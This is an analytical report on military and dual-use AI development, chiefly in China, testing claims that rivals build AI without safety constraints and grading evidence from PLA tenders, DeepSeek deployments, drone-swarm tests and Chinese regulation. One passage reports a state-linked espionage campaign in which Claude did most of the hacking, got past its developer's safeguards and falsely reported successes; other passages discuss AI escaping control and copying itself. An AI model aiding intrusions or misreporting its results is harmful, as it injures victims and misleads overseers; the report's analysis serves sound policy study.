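# AI development in China, Russia and North Korea, and what it means for safety rules and safety-focused developers in the West

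## Putting the claim in a form that evidence can test

China, Russia and North Korea are developing artificial intelligence for their armed forces and intelligence services. Much of it is dual-use, meaning it has both civilian and military or intelligence uses. The same language model, for example, can summarise a company's invoices or intercepted messages. Politicians, officials and company heads in the United States often say that these states build such systems without safety constraints. Many of them conclude that Western governments and companies should therefore adopt only mild constraints or none.

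The worry is older than today's chatbots. A study that the US Air Force commissioned from the research institute RAND for fiscal year 2017 examined whether China, Russia or the United States had "exploitable vulnerabilities" because of ethical or cultural limits on military AI. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* attributes the Biden administration's restrictions on chip sales to China partly to a related belief that the first country to reach artificial general intelligence, roughly AI as able as people at most tasks, would dominate for good.

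The argument returned in September 2026, when leaders of several AI companies called for slower development. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent warned that "nothing else would matter" if China won the AI race (Gonzalez, *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting*, 2026). The Pentagon's top AI officer responded to the calls for a slowdown by saying that "unilateral disarmament is the wrong approach" (Graham, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*, 2026).

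Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, gives a fuller version of the claim in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He writes that projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party "will run the alignment risks that US companies are carefully preventing". Alignment is the work of getting an AI system to pursue the aims its developers intend. Even if those projects avoided the risks, he adds, they could dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, quotes the passage and accepts that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but finds the argument about a Chinese lead "more asserted than demonstrated".

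People who share the premise do not all draw the same conclusion from it. In his essay, Amodei pleads for slowing down, but only within the limits set by the American lead. His colleague Jack Clark told a US House committee that winning the race was "necessary but not sufficient", because "we have to get safety right" as well (Clark 2025, *Testimony of Jack Clark*). So the claim about rivals needs testing separately from the policies people base on it.

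### Three claims in one

The argument against constraints at home has three parts, and each can be true while the others are false:

1. The state in question lacks safety constraints on its military and dual-use AI.
2. That state is capable enough for the lack to matter.
3. Constraints at home would cost the West its lead.

A state could lack every constraint and be too weak for anyone abroad to notice. Another could be strong and tightly constrained. And even against a rival both strong and reckless, a particular Western safety rule might cost nothing that counts. Someone who gives each part a 70% chance, and treats the three as independent, should give the whole only about 34%. (The figures are invented, and the parts are probably not fully independent, but the drop is real enough.)

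Part one covers three fears. A developer that skips precautions could suffer a loss of control, meaning that an AI system acts against its developers' intentions in a way they cannot stop. An army without rules could use a weapon that a more scrupulous army would not. A lack of rules could also save time. Amodei's prediction of military domination doesn't depend on any of these. It applies "even if they avoid those risks", so a careful China with the best models would be just as threatening militarily. The word "unrestricted" therefore matters only for accidents, conduct in war and perhaps speed, and each of these needs its own evidence.

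Part two depends on capability, which people usually measure by frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A country's lead is how many months its best models are ahead of another country's. Anthropic argued in a May 2026 paper that democracies have a substantial lead in computing power but that Chinese laboratories are "not far behind" in model intelligence. *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, an issue of the newsletter ChinAI, attacked the company's writing on China as confident but without a basis in fact. Vagle (2026) argues in *Fear of China’s AI Is the New Missile Gap* that the argument against pacing is based on a misreading of what Beijing can do.

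Bauschard raises a different objection, that a claim about who leads has to specify what they lead in. One country may have the best model while another has more robots, more factories or better cyber defences, and the gap that matters is one that changes what one side can do to the other. This seems right, and it applies to both China and the United States. Having the top model on a leaderboard does not by itself put a country's drones in the air or guarantee that its military uses AI better than the other's.

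A lead also differs from catch-up time, which is how long a follower would need to reach the leader's level if the leader stopped. The two would be equal only if the follower's speed did not depend on the leader, and it may depend a good deal. For example, the follower may use distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. A follower that is six months behind and has been relying on the leader's models could need much longer than six months to catch up without them.

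That possibility also bears on part three. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues that slowing development in the United States would slow China too, because the American models within Chinese companies' reach would be less capable. *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, goes further and judges the whole effect of AI safety on the race "too small to matter", so small that even its direction is uncertain. The essay uses "safety" narrowly, to mean preventing hostile superintelligence, so its judgment does not cover every rule described as a safety rule.

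Part three also depends on what the West would do. A safety requirement is a safety constraint that a government imposes on AI developers by law or order. A safety-focused developer is a company that has publicly committed to limit or delay its models on safety grounds, whether or not the law requires it. Pacing is deliberately slowing the growth of AI capability. Amodei says explicitly that this does not mean halting training or technical progress. In Leicht and Singer (2026), *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*, Anton Leicht notes that the industry has yet to settle whether to define pacing by what models can do, by how companies allocate computing power, or by how they divide resources between running current models and building new ones. The number of months lost would differ under each definition. The West might lose no months under a ban on one type of weapon, since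 such a ban need not affect the training of models.

### Four kinds of safety constraint

A safety constraint is a law, military rule, developer's safeguard or outside check that limits what an AI system may do or how its makers build it. Safety constraints differ so much that describing a country as having or lacking them is nearly useless.

Law can bind the state itself. A parliament can ban its army from using a certain weapon, and a court can object if the army uses it anyway. There is little such law on military AI. Researchers at Harvard's Belfer Center call the legal guardrails around AI systems that help commanders decide, and around autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action once activated, "a work in progress". A US Senate panel has approved rules in this area, according to Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous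 Weapons Rules* (2026), but a panel's approval does not make them law. There is even less law between states. CIGI's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails* reports that China, Russia, Israel and the United States all refused to sign a joint declaration at the 2026 summit on responsible military AI in Spain, so the refusal is evidence about Washington as much as about Beijing and Moscow.

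Armed forces also write rules for themselves, especially about when a human must approve an attack. Soldiers may follow these rules strictly, but the institution that wrote them can often waive them, and in a secretive state outsiders may never find out.

Developers build safeguards into models by training them to refuse certain requests or by putting filters around them. How well these safeguards last depends on how users access the model. A company that runs a model on its own servers can keep the filters in place. An open-weight model's trained parameters are public, so anyone, including an army, can download it, remove the filters and train away the refusals while keeping the model's abilities.

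Finally, outside testing means that someone independent of the developer examines a system and can report what they find. Amodei proposes placing evaluators inside each company with access much like an employee's. He has committed Anthropic to admitting them, which is the first step of a three-step plan. Reporting matters as much as access, because if a state laboratory tests a model thoroughly but publishes nothing, foreigners cannot tell whether it tested the model at all.

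A state can have one of these and lack another because different people impose them, and for different reasons. A government might require chatbot developers to block political topics, check that they comply and punish those that do not, while its army puts the same underlying model into a targeting system under no published rule. China has the civilian controls. Project Ploughshares' *DeepSeek and the reality check for military AI* describes tighter government oversight there than in the United States, particularly in politically sensitive domains. A model censored for civilian use can also be used by the military, since the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, is adopting commercially available language models, according to Emerging Technology Observatory's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*. Censorship shows that a government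 can constrain its developers, but it does not show whether the government also constrains its generals or cares about loss of control.

The United States offers a contrasting example. *Top Pentagon Official Rejects Anthropic Researcher's AI Warning* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, wants to use AI "for all lawful purposes, in an unconstrained way". The Pentagon had rejected Anthropic's demand for extra safeguards on military use as an infringement of the military's authority. Michael accepts legal limits but rejects additional limits set by the developer. A foreign analyst who saw only the words "in an unconstrained way" would wrongly report that the American military was unrestricted, and Western analysts can make the same mistake when reading Chinese or Russian officials.

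### What evidence from closed states can show

Direct observation is rare, so analysts work from traces. Each kind of trace supports some conclusions and not others.

| Evidence | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Official statements | The position a government wants others to hear | Whether anyone acts on it |
| State media | The favoured message; sometimes that an object exists | Whether the object works as described |
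| Patents | An idea that someone thought worth protecting | Whether anyone built it |
| Research papers | What a team tried, often with results | Whether the armed forces took it up |
| Tenders | A capability that a military wants and may pay for | Whether a supplier delivered it, and whether it works |
| Tests of released models | How the public version behaves, refusals included | How unreleased or military versions behave |
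| Recovered hardware | A system in use, and its components | What orders governed it, and how typical it is |

Statements by officials and state media are the easiest evidence to over-read. When Amodei called for pacing, China's foreign ministry dismissed the call as "fearmongering". In his exchange with Leicht, Scott Singer attributes this response more to geopolitics than to a permanent stance, and thinks the position may change once Chinese companies see dangerous behaviour in their own models. *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance* (Chen, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, quotes Chinese experts as saying that no winner can escape AI's risks. The article is good evidence that Beijing is content to circulate that message, but it doesn't show how the PLA tests its software.

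Released models are a surprisingly good source of evidence for a country as closed as China. *Red Lines* (2026) counts at least seven Chinese developers that release capable models with open weights, which anyone can download. Foreign researchers can therefore run the models and test their safeguards themselves instead of relying on the developers' claims. These tests provide evidence only about the third kind of constraint, and only for the released version of each model.

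Tenders have become the main source of evidence on Chinese military AI. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) draws on more than 9,000 AI-related requests that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. Some are very specific. One sought a system to control more than 80 airborne assets at once over distances of more than 200 miles. But many involve small sums and deadlines of three to six months, which suggests experiments and prototypes, and the researchers found no request for a major weapons system. Their definition of "AI-related" also covers virtual-reality platforms and data collection, and their data include no classified documents. Probasco and colleagues say that the requests do not show whether workable systems resulted or whether the PLA adopted them.

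Contract awards are stronger evidence, because a supplier has at least agreed to deliver. CSET's *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, from the same Georgetown University centre, shows research institutions with no well-documented defence links winning PLA contracts for AI products with clear military uses. But contract paperwork can also mislead. *The Private Firms Powering China's Military AI Push* (2026) describes a 266-person IT firm that the PLA banned from its procurement for a year for falsifying bidding documents, an offence the article calls "common enough".

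An example with invented numbers shows how little a tender should change a careful reader's estimate. Suppose that tenders for some capability appear in 90% of cases where a real programme exists, and in 60% of cases where none does, because offices commission studies, try out cheap prototypes and drop projects. Suppose also that the reader initially gives a programme a 50% chance. Out of 100 such cases, 50 have a programme, and 45 of those produce a tender. Of the 50 without a programme, 30 also produce a tender. So 45 of the 75 cases with a tender have a real programme, and seeing a tender raises the probability from 50% to 60%.

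The tender multiplies the odds of a programme by 90/60, or 1.5, which raises the probability from 50% to 60%. Ten tenders would multiply the odds by about 58 and raise the probability from 50% to 98% if each were independent evidence, but ten requests from one enthusiastic procurement office are closer to a single piece of evidence. A recovered drone with the capability would be much stronger evidence. If analysts would find one in 30% of cases with a programme and 1% of cases without, a single find would raise the probability from 60% to about 98%.

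The same arithmetic applies when a state says nothing about its safeguards. Nand Mulchandani, then acting director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, said that China and Russia were developing autonomous combat systems "without providing any evidence of adequate technical or ethical safeguards". The National Interest's *Can Chinese and Russian Drones Attack Without Human Approval?* quotes him and then suggests that certain ethical constraints may not exist for weapons developers there. That may be true, but how strongly silence supports it depends on how often a state would publish its safeguards if it had any. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a secretive state would do so in only 20% of cases. Its silence should then raise the probability that it has none from 50% to just 56%. For an open government that would publish in 95% of cases, the same silence should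 raise the probability from 50% to about 95%.

### Grading what the evidence establishes

Four grades keep a wish apart from a weapon. They apply to one capability of one state at a time.

- **Stated aim:** officials, doctrine, patents or research papers show that people in the state want the capability or have thought about how to get it.
- **Attempted purchase:** the armed forces or security services have issued a tender, signed a contract or set money aside.
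- **Tested:** a working system has gone through a trial, and there is evidence for this beyond the maker's own publicity.
- **Fielded:** units have the system and use it in operations.

The best evidence for a claim sets its grade, and adding weaker evidence does not raise it. Nine thousand tenders are still evidence only of attempted purchase. The airborne-control request that Probasco and colleagues found stays at that grade until someone sees such a system fly. Even a tested or fielded system may work badly.

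A low grade reflects only what outsiders can establish, and a secret programme may be well ahead of that, so the grade doesn't show that the programme is harmless. The gap is likely to be widest for a state that publishes no tenders, because a search for them would find nothing whether or not a programme existed.

Claims about safeguards deserve the same suspicion as claims about weapons. A general who declares that humans will always make the decision to fire has stated an aim. Showing that the rule is applied in practice takes further evidence, such as a control in the recovered software that waits for an operator's approval, or an account from an inspector who has watched the unit at work. A high grade for a weapon also doesn't establish what constraints apply to it, because an army can field an AI-guided drone under strict orders or none, and the wreckage may look the same.

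## Judging the evidence on China's military and security AI

Although the PLA is secretive, it advertises for suppliers on a procurement website, its academics publish in journals, and its officers argue about tactics in its newspaper, PLA Daily. Most of this material concerns what the PLA wants. Much less of it covers what PLA units already have or what rules they follow, and Nouwens (2025), in *AI and the PLA’s New Revolution in Military Affairs*, concludes that nobody can accurately measure how far AI has spread through the PLA's current forces.

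### Why the PLA wants software to help it decide

Xi Jinping, who leads the Communist Party and the commission that commands the armed forces, has set the PLA three overlapping stages of modernisation. Mechanisation supplies modern ships, aircraft and vehicles. Informatisation connects them and collects their data. The third stage, which the PLA calls "intelligentization", uses AI to sort that data, speed up decisions and automate weapons. Chinese strategists expect future wars to be won by the side that first finds and hits its enemy's command posts, sensors and communications.

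*The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, Lathrop and colleagues, RAND, 2026) reviews more than 100 articles from 16 journals and from official media, published between January 2024 and July 2025. Most of the research concerned the kill chain, the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it. Two writers from an air defence brigade in the Eastern Theater Command, which faces Taiwan, imagine a system like a taxi dispatch service. Commanders would issue a live list of targets, and software would match a weapon to each one, assign the strikes and complete the chain by itself.

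AI attracts the PLA partly because of its speed and partly because the PLA has a low opinion of its own officers. The PLA last fought a major war in 1979, against Vietnam, and Chinese commentators call the resulting softness "peace disease". *Peace Disease* (Jones, Heginbotham and Byman, 2026) examines whether the PLA is ready for battle. In its list of "five incapables", the PLA says its officers often struggle to judge a situation, understand what their superiors intend, make decisions, deploy forces and handle surprises.

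*China's AI Arsenal* (2026), an essay in Foreign Affairs by researchers at the Georgetown centre CSET, argues that China's leaders do not trust the PLA's chain of command and that the PLA may be tempted to substitute decision-support systems, which gather information and propose actions to a commander, for weak officers. The second claim is an inference from motive, and the essay gives no case of this happening. The motive is still worrying, because an officer who cannot judge a situation unaided will find it hard to notice when the software is wrong.

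Lack of combat experience also makes China's military AI worse. Military AI needs data that isn't on the internet, such as the electronic signatures of enemy radars, and an army that hasn't fought has little of it. China has tried to learn from the war in Ukraine instead. The Star's *How quickly is China learning from the Ukraine war’s latest drone tactics?* (2026) describes that effort as the most systematic of any outside power, though limited because China is not fighting in the war.

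### What the PLA has tried to buy

The largest body of evidence is still the roughly 9,000 procurement requests that Probasco and colleagues at CSET assembled. They used keywords and a language model to pick these from a larger collection of procurement documents, translated them with the model, and then read a large subset by hand, checking the Chinese originals. The subset covers command, communications, computing, cyber operations, intelligence, surveillance and targeting. They left most robots and autonomous vehicles for later studies. They did not count requests by type, because many mix several tasks or give too little detail, so the study shows where interest clusters but gives no proportions. The documents are no longer online and the researchers don't cite them individually, which makes their readings hard for others to check.

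For command, the PLA wanted software that would read news, social media and business data and predict unrest or political tension abroad. Other requests concerned a "collaborative tactical cloud" to link scouts with artillery and other support. Most targeting requests covered finding, identifying and tracking things, including people in camouflage, and a few covered measuring damage after a strike.

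Undersea tracking comes up often, probably because American submarines are harder to detect than Chinese ones. The PLA asked for algorithms to recognise vessels by their sound, improve torpedo homing and build three-dimensional images of small underwater objects. It also wanted large amounts of data on salinity, temperature and background noise. A fishing fleet could use much of that data too, but Probasco and colleagues assume a military purpose because the buyer is the PLA.

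The space requests are the weakest evidence in the set. Several were for methods of determining a satellite's orbit and orientation, which would help someone trying to hit it. But these requests were short, "algorithm" may just mean ordinary orbital mechanics, and the Chinese word for "target" can also mean any object that a sensor picks out.

The requests for deepfakes (realistic fake video or audio) are much harder to explain away. One was for an "intelligent deepfake system" with a library of samples in at least ten languages and tools for swapping faces in videos. Another was for portable deepfake equipment for use in Tibet. The PLA also sought defences against deepfakes, including a package of four detection models. Other requests were for tools to monitor individuals. One such tool would screen the online activity of thousands of people, possibly the PLA's own soldiers, for gambling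 and the use of software that evades censorship.

All of this is evidence only of attempted purchases, so it reveals more about constraints than about capability. An office that openly advertises for a system to fake videos in Tibet evidently does not expect a rule to stop it. For that use, the lack of a working prohibition is better established than the existence of the system.

### DeepSeek and the gap between notices and products

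In October 2025 Reuters published a review of hundreds of research papers, patents and procurement records. The most concrete example was the P60, a vehicle that state arms maker Norinco unveiled in February 2025. It can reportedly carry out combat-support tasks by itself at 50 kilometres per hour, using a model from DeepSeek, one of China's best-known AI companies. Reuters also saw a dozen PLA tenders from 2025 that indicated the use of DeepSeek models, and one that named Qwen, a rival model family from Alibaba. Two dozen tenders and patents concerned drones that would recognise and track targets or fly in formation with little human intervention. Beihang University, for example, filed a patent for using DeepSeek to help a drone swarm deal with small drones and light aircraft.

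Reuters could not establish whether all the products had been built. It also could not determine whether anyone had fulfilled a November 2024 tender for robot dogs that would scout in packs and clear explosives, although state media had shown armed robot dogs in earlier drills. The P60 has been built, but an unveiling by its manufacturer is publicity, so the vehicle cannot be graded as tested.

Researchers at Xi'an Technological University said that their DeepSeek-based system assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, a job that would take human planners 48 hours. Reuters could not verify this. At those rates, the system would handle about 208 scenarios a second, and the human planners would spend about 17 seconds on each. That is very little time for people to assess a battlefield scenario, so the system probably wasn't doing the work that a planning staff does.

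The research uses both American and Chinese chips. Reuters found that over two years, the PLA's National University of Defense Technology and seven other defence-linked universities filed 35 patent applications that mentioned Nvidia's A100 chip, which Washington barred from export to China in 2022. They filed 15 that mentioned Huawei's Ascend chips. The documents don't show when the Nvidia chips entered China, so some may have arrived before the ban.

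*DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* (Cheung and Lau, 2025), published by the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research institute, identifies dozens of procurement documents over six months that explicitly called for tools based on DeepSeek. Private firms had won most of the contracts. These documents are a tiny number beside the notices on the PLA's procurement platform, which posts around 25,000 a day, or some 4.5 million in six months. Most of those notices have nothing to do with AI, so a fairer comparison would be with AI notices only, but nobody has published that figure. Police forces are also adopting DeepSeek for tasks such as analysing camera footage, but most of these projects are pilots, and officers mainly use the model to draft documents.

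Later notices show the PLA seeking a wider range of models for more uses. In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and a second congressional committee published an investigation of Chinese models, and IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026) describes the military records in it. In January 2026 the PLA sought servers for a command system that would support work with both DeepSeek and Qwen. In a May notice, it named four Chinese model families for building software and AI agents, and required all of them to run on an internal network with no internet connection. In July it sought DeepSeek or Qwen to help write medical records.

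The condition in the May notice matters for safety because a developer whose model runs on a sealed network cannot see what the army uses it for, update its filters or cut off access.

### Exercises and demonstrations in 2026

Wang and colleagues found many accounts of PLA units using AI to manage warehouses and supplies. The PLA publications they read also described concepts for swarms and faster kill chains, but gave no evidence of concrete applications. Their review stops in July 2025, and more evidence has appeared since.

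In January 2026 state television reported that researchers at the National University of Defense Technology had tested swarm software on real drones, with one operator controlling more than 200. In March it broadcast what it called the first full demonstration of Atlas, a system in which ground vehicles launch and direct a swarm. By September a research institute of the state electronics group CETC was writing that China was moving from small demonstrations to "systematic deployment" (Liang, 2026, *Drone swarm tech valued by both defense and civilian sectors*). The institute sells this technology, so it has a commercial interest in making this claim, but it also acknowledged that hundreds of drones flying together can look impressive without being effective in combat.

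China Military Online, the PLA's website, carried two short videos in August. *Unmanned Equipment Deployed in Combat Training* (2026) shows soldiers exercising alongside robot dogs and drones, and *When Drones Swoop* (2026) shows army drones scouting and attacking an unmanned vessel. It is unclear from either caption whether a person or a program chose the target.

Drone swarms therefore reach the grade of "tested" only if state television counts as separate from the makers, which is generous, since the state owns both. None of this evidence shows a swarm choosing its own targets under jamming, or a unit using one in operations. *China’s AI Arsenal* goes further and says that the PLA "is delivering", citing its development of swarms that can coordinate attacks. The same centre's study of the requests, published a few weeks earlier, left open whether the PLA had adopted what it asked for,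 which fits the evidence better.

### Cyber operations

Cyber operations are the only area where the evidence includes use against real victims. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it judged, with high confidence, to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used its Claude model in an espionage campaign against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. The group broke into a few of them. Anthropic estimated that the model did 80 to 90% of the work, with people stepping in at a few decision points. The model also made mistakes, including some false reports of success.

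This campaign deserves the grade "fielded", with two reservations. The attribution comes from one company, which can see how its own model was used but has published little that would let outsiders check who was behind the accounts. The model was also American, so the campaign provides no evidence about safeguards in Chinese models. It does show that Chinese operators will use AI offensively when they can get it, and that a Western developer's safeguards failed to stop them at first.

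In a July 2026 purchasing notice, the PLA also specified DeepSeek for a cyber range, a closed network where personnel practise, and asked for it to support "intelligent attack". The congressional committees did not identify a live operation in which the PLA had used DeepSeek. They reported with "moderate confidence" that repeated visits to the AI company Zhipu by people associated with a PLA cyber unit pointed to a channel between the company and the unit, but did not say what the visitors discussed.

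A model's name is little help in identifying who is using it. The House Homeland Security Committee describes break-ins at several large South Korean banks and other financial institutions in the autumn of 2026. The attacker reportedly used a Chinese-built tool running on a DeepSeek model. Anyone can download both, so their use is not evidence that Beijing was involved.

### Worries inside the PLA

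PLA writers see risks in AI. Those whom Wang and colleagues read worry that models will invent facts, that enemies will feed them fake signals and maps, and that officers will see only what the software shows them. Some fear that models will make errors so unlike human ones that nobody will think to look for them. Liu Kui, of the Nanjing Army Command College, argues that a model cannot take responsibility for an action, so its users need clear lines of accountability. *China's military warned against 'dangers of AI sycophancy' on the battlefield* (Liu, 2026) reports that in June 2026 PLA Daily described sycophancy, the tendency of models to bend facts towards what the user already believes, as a "severe threat".

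According to Cheung and Lau, analysts in the PLA and defence institutes complain that tests of DeepSeek used too few samples and that others could not reproduce the results when networks were under strain. One of DeepSeek's compact models sometimes produced over-aggressive target assignments. Supporters of the model recommend checks on tampering, leaks and access. Those checks would protect it from an enemy but would do little to stop it from picking the wrong target without interference.

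These worries are probably sincere. They appear in Chinese, in publications for soldiers and engineers, and they concern losing battles, which any army wants to avoid. They are some evidence that the PLA cares whether its AI works. But the articles contain officers' warnings rather than rules, and they do not establish that any unit must test its software before using it.

Wang and colleagues found little in the PLA literature about AI escaping human control, helping to spread weapons of mass destruction, or escalating a crisis. They cannot tell why. PLA researchers may not appreciate these risks, may discuss them only in classified journals, or may leave them to civilian experts, some of whom do write about them. Readers who worry more about losing control of AI than about a misfired missile have more reason to be troubled by this absence than by anything in the tenders, though it is weak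 evidence.

### The Party's demand for control

Some people expect the Communist Party to limit military AI, because a party that insists on controlling the armed forces is unlikely to give that control to a machine. The PLA's structure lends this some support. Every unit has a Party committee that supervises its most important decisions, and commanders share responsibility for the unit with a political commissar. Between July and November 2026, PLA Daily ran at least four articles on giving front-line commanders more freedom, because drone warfare moves faster than a chain of approvals. But DroneXL's *China's PLA Studies Ukraine's Delta, but Its Officers Still Ask First* (2026) reports that in the most detailed of these articles, major operations stayed under central command and delegation had limits.

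The newspaper has also said for years that AI cannot replace commanders. In *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, Lim (2026) doubts that the military can stick to that position.

The doubt seems justified, because Party control is different from human control at the moment of attack. The Party fears disobedience, and a program that carries out a plan approved in Beijing might look more obedient than a colonel with discretion. A leadership that distrusts its officers could therefore centralise the big decisions and automate the small ones, and both steps would strengthen its hold. Political control makes it unlikely that China would let software start a war, but it offers much less protection to people facing drones during one.

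### What China says it would ban

China's defence leaders have publicly committed to keeping humans in control of weapons. In 2018, the Chinese delegation to the UN talks in Geneva supported a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, but not on developing or building them.

How much that would forbid depends on the definition. In working papers for the Geneva talks in 2018 and 2022, China listed five characteristics of an unacceptable autonomous weapon. It is lethal, operates without human intervention or control throughout its task, and cannot be stopped once started. It also kills regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets, and learns from its surroundings, expanding its abilities beyond what humans expected.

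The definition is most naturally read as requiring a weapon to have all five characteristics. If any one were enough, rifles would be banned simply for being lethal. Four examples show how little the definition covers.

| Weapon | Lethal | No human control | Cannot be stopped | Kills regardless of target | Learns beyond expectations | Banned? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone that hunts radars by itself; its operator can call it off | Yes | Arguable | No | No | No | No |
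| Swarm that attacks any tank in a set area after jamming has cut its radio link | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Contact mine adrift at sea | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Machine that kills whomever it meets, has no off switch and teaches itself new methods | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Most people mean the first two when they talk about killer robots, and both would be legal under this definition. No general would want the fourth, because it would kill his own troops. The laws of war already prohibit indiscriminate attacks, so the proposed ban would add almost nothing. A manufacturer could also exempt any weapon from the ban by fitting an off switch.

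The 2022 paper also describes acceptable autonomous weapons, which must always remain under human control and which a person must be able to suspend at any time. The swarm in the second row fails that test once its link is gone. The paper doesn't say that everything outside the acceptable class is forbidden. A more charitable reading could assume so, which would make China's policy quite demanding, but PLA research is heading away from such a ban. Cheung and Lau report that one of DeepSeek's attractions is that small versions can run aboard a drone and keep working when jamming cuts the connection, at which point nobody can suspend the drone.

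China has not committed to either reading. It endorsed the call to action from the first summit on responsible military AI in 2023, but not the document from the second summit in 2024. The UN talks in November 2026 ended with an agreement to hold more talks, according to CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

China's commitment on nuclear weapons is clearer. In November 2024 Xi and President Joe Biden affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use them. The promise fits China's interests, since the Party guards that decision more closely than any other, and it would be surprising if Beijing were secretly planning to break it. But the promise covers only the decision, not the warnings and advice that lead up to it. A leader could keep it and still order a launch because software had mistaken an exercise for an attack. This is the more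 likely route to disaster, because the PLA has requested systems that interpret world events for strategic decision-makers. The agreement also has no means of inspection.

### Verdicts on the four kinds of constraint

This report grades legal limits on the Chinese state as a stated aim. The CSET, Reuters, Jamestown and RAND studies report no Chinese law that limits what the PLA may do with AI. China's proposed international ban is so narrow that accepting it would change little. The nuclear statement is more credible because Beijing has good reasons to honour it, but it is a political declaration with no legal force.

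The armed forces' own rules also rate as a stated aim. Leaders promise human control and PLA analysts recommend it, but no published PLA rule sets out when a person must approve an attack by an autonomous weapon. Unpublished rules probably exist for particular weapons, since every army has firing procedures, but what they require is unknown. Party committees and commissars are in place throughout the force, so they would rate as fielded as a check on officers, but they remain untested as a check on software.

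The public evidence does not show whether developers' safeguards remain in the versions of models that the PLA uses. The PLA can run open-weight models on sealed networks and remove any safeguards that restrict its use of them. Beijing regulates civilian chatbots, but those rules have no documented effect on military networks.

Outside testing of China's military AI systems does not reach even the lowest grade. PLA institutes test models and criticise the results, which has some value, but they belong to the organisation that wants to use the models. No independent evaluator is known to have examined a Chinese military AI system, and no Chinese official is known to have proposed allowing it.

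"Unrestricted" is thus roughly right about constraints from outside the PLA and unproven about those within it. It is wrong if it means that the PLA doesn't care whether its AI is reliable. For someone worried about accidents, the strongest evidence against China is that PLA leaders distrust their own officers and want software to make up for them, while Chinese military writers say little about losing control of that software.

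## Judging whether Chinese developers and regulators apply safety measures

The PLA gets its language models from companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba, which build them for the public. Regulators have enforced some rules on these companies for years, but the strictest rules cover what a chatbot may tell people in China. The rules on models that escape human control or help someone build a weapon are newer and mostly advisory.

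### From content rules to loss of control

The main binding rules for chatbots are the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) and six other agencies brought into force in August 2023. A company whose public service could influence opinion must assess its security and register its algorithm with the CAC. For the assessment, a 2024 technical standard requires the developer to write at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks, and at least 90% of the answers it samples must be acceptable. The list starts with subversion and other breaches of "core socialist values" and also includes discrimination, trade secrets and privacy. A chatbot that praised a bombing would fail, but the test does not check whether a model can evade supervision.

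The Measures exempt organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. The exemption covers an army running a model on its own network. It also covers a laboratory experimenting with an unreleased model, and a loss of control could well begin there.

China's content rules seem to shape the models. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government testing body, found that Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, was heavily censored in Chinese but relatively uncensored in English, Spanish and Arabic. This is most likely because developers put the most training effort into passing their regulator's tests.

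Since September 2025, providers have also had to label AI-generated text, images, audio and video, both visibly and in the file's metadata. The CAC enforces this with three other agencies. Labels help against fraud and fake news but don't address loss of control over AI systems. The PLA has also requested deepfake tools, which suggests that the state does not expect to label fake content it produces itself.

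Developers can also face lawsuits. *China AI Safety Regulation Monthly Monitor, Issue 2 (October 2026)* (Yablonskaya, 2026) describes a Supreme People's Court opinion under which the provider of a generative AI program is liable for harm only if it is also at fault, though greater autonomy in the system raises its duty of care. This gives companies a financial reason to be careful about ordinary harms, but a much weaker reason to prevent a catastrophe that no company could pay for.

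The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) traces loss of control in Chinese guidance back to September 2024. The first edition of the AI Safety Governance Framework, drawn up that year under the CAC's guidance, included the possibility that a future AI could obtain resources by itself, copy itself and compete with humans for control. The 2025 edition added a sudden leap in intelligence to the scenario, made preventing loss of control a principle, and listed the spread of knowledge about nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons as a risk.

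In the preface to the third edition, *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), the national standards committee TC260 says AI already shows signs of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better ones. The committee calls for vigilance about whether the pace will exceed human control. A new appendix covers agents, programs that carry out tasks instead of only answering questions. The framework also makes promoting innovation the "first priority" (第一要务), so a developer could cite it to justify taking a risk.

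Wen Yuheng, a law scholar in Beijing, explains in 华侨网's *人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026) ("AI safety governance, upgraded again!") that the framework is non-binding guidance, but that regulators can use it as a yardstick when they supervise a company. That could give it more force than voluntary guidance has in a country where companies can safely ignore their regulator. However, Wang Zhiwei, an official at a CAC technical centre, admits in CCTV News's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), a report on the framework's priorities, that China still needs routine professional testing of models' guardrails.

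The rules for agents are more specific. In May 2026 the CAC and other agencies issued guidelines that require developers to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour by agents. The guidelines list "operational loss of control" as a risk and give users the final decision on an agent's autonomous choices. They apply more directly to an agent that deletes the wrong files than to one that hides its intentions, but a developer would need some of the same tools for both.

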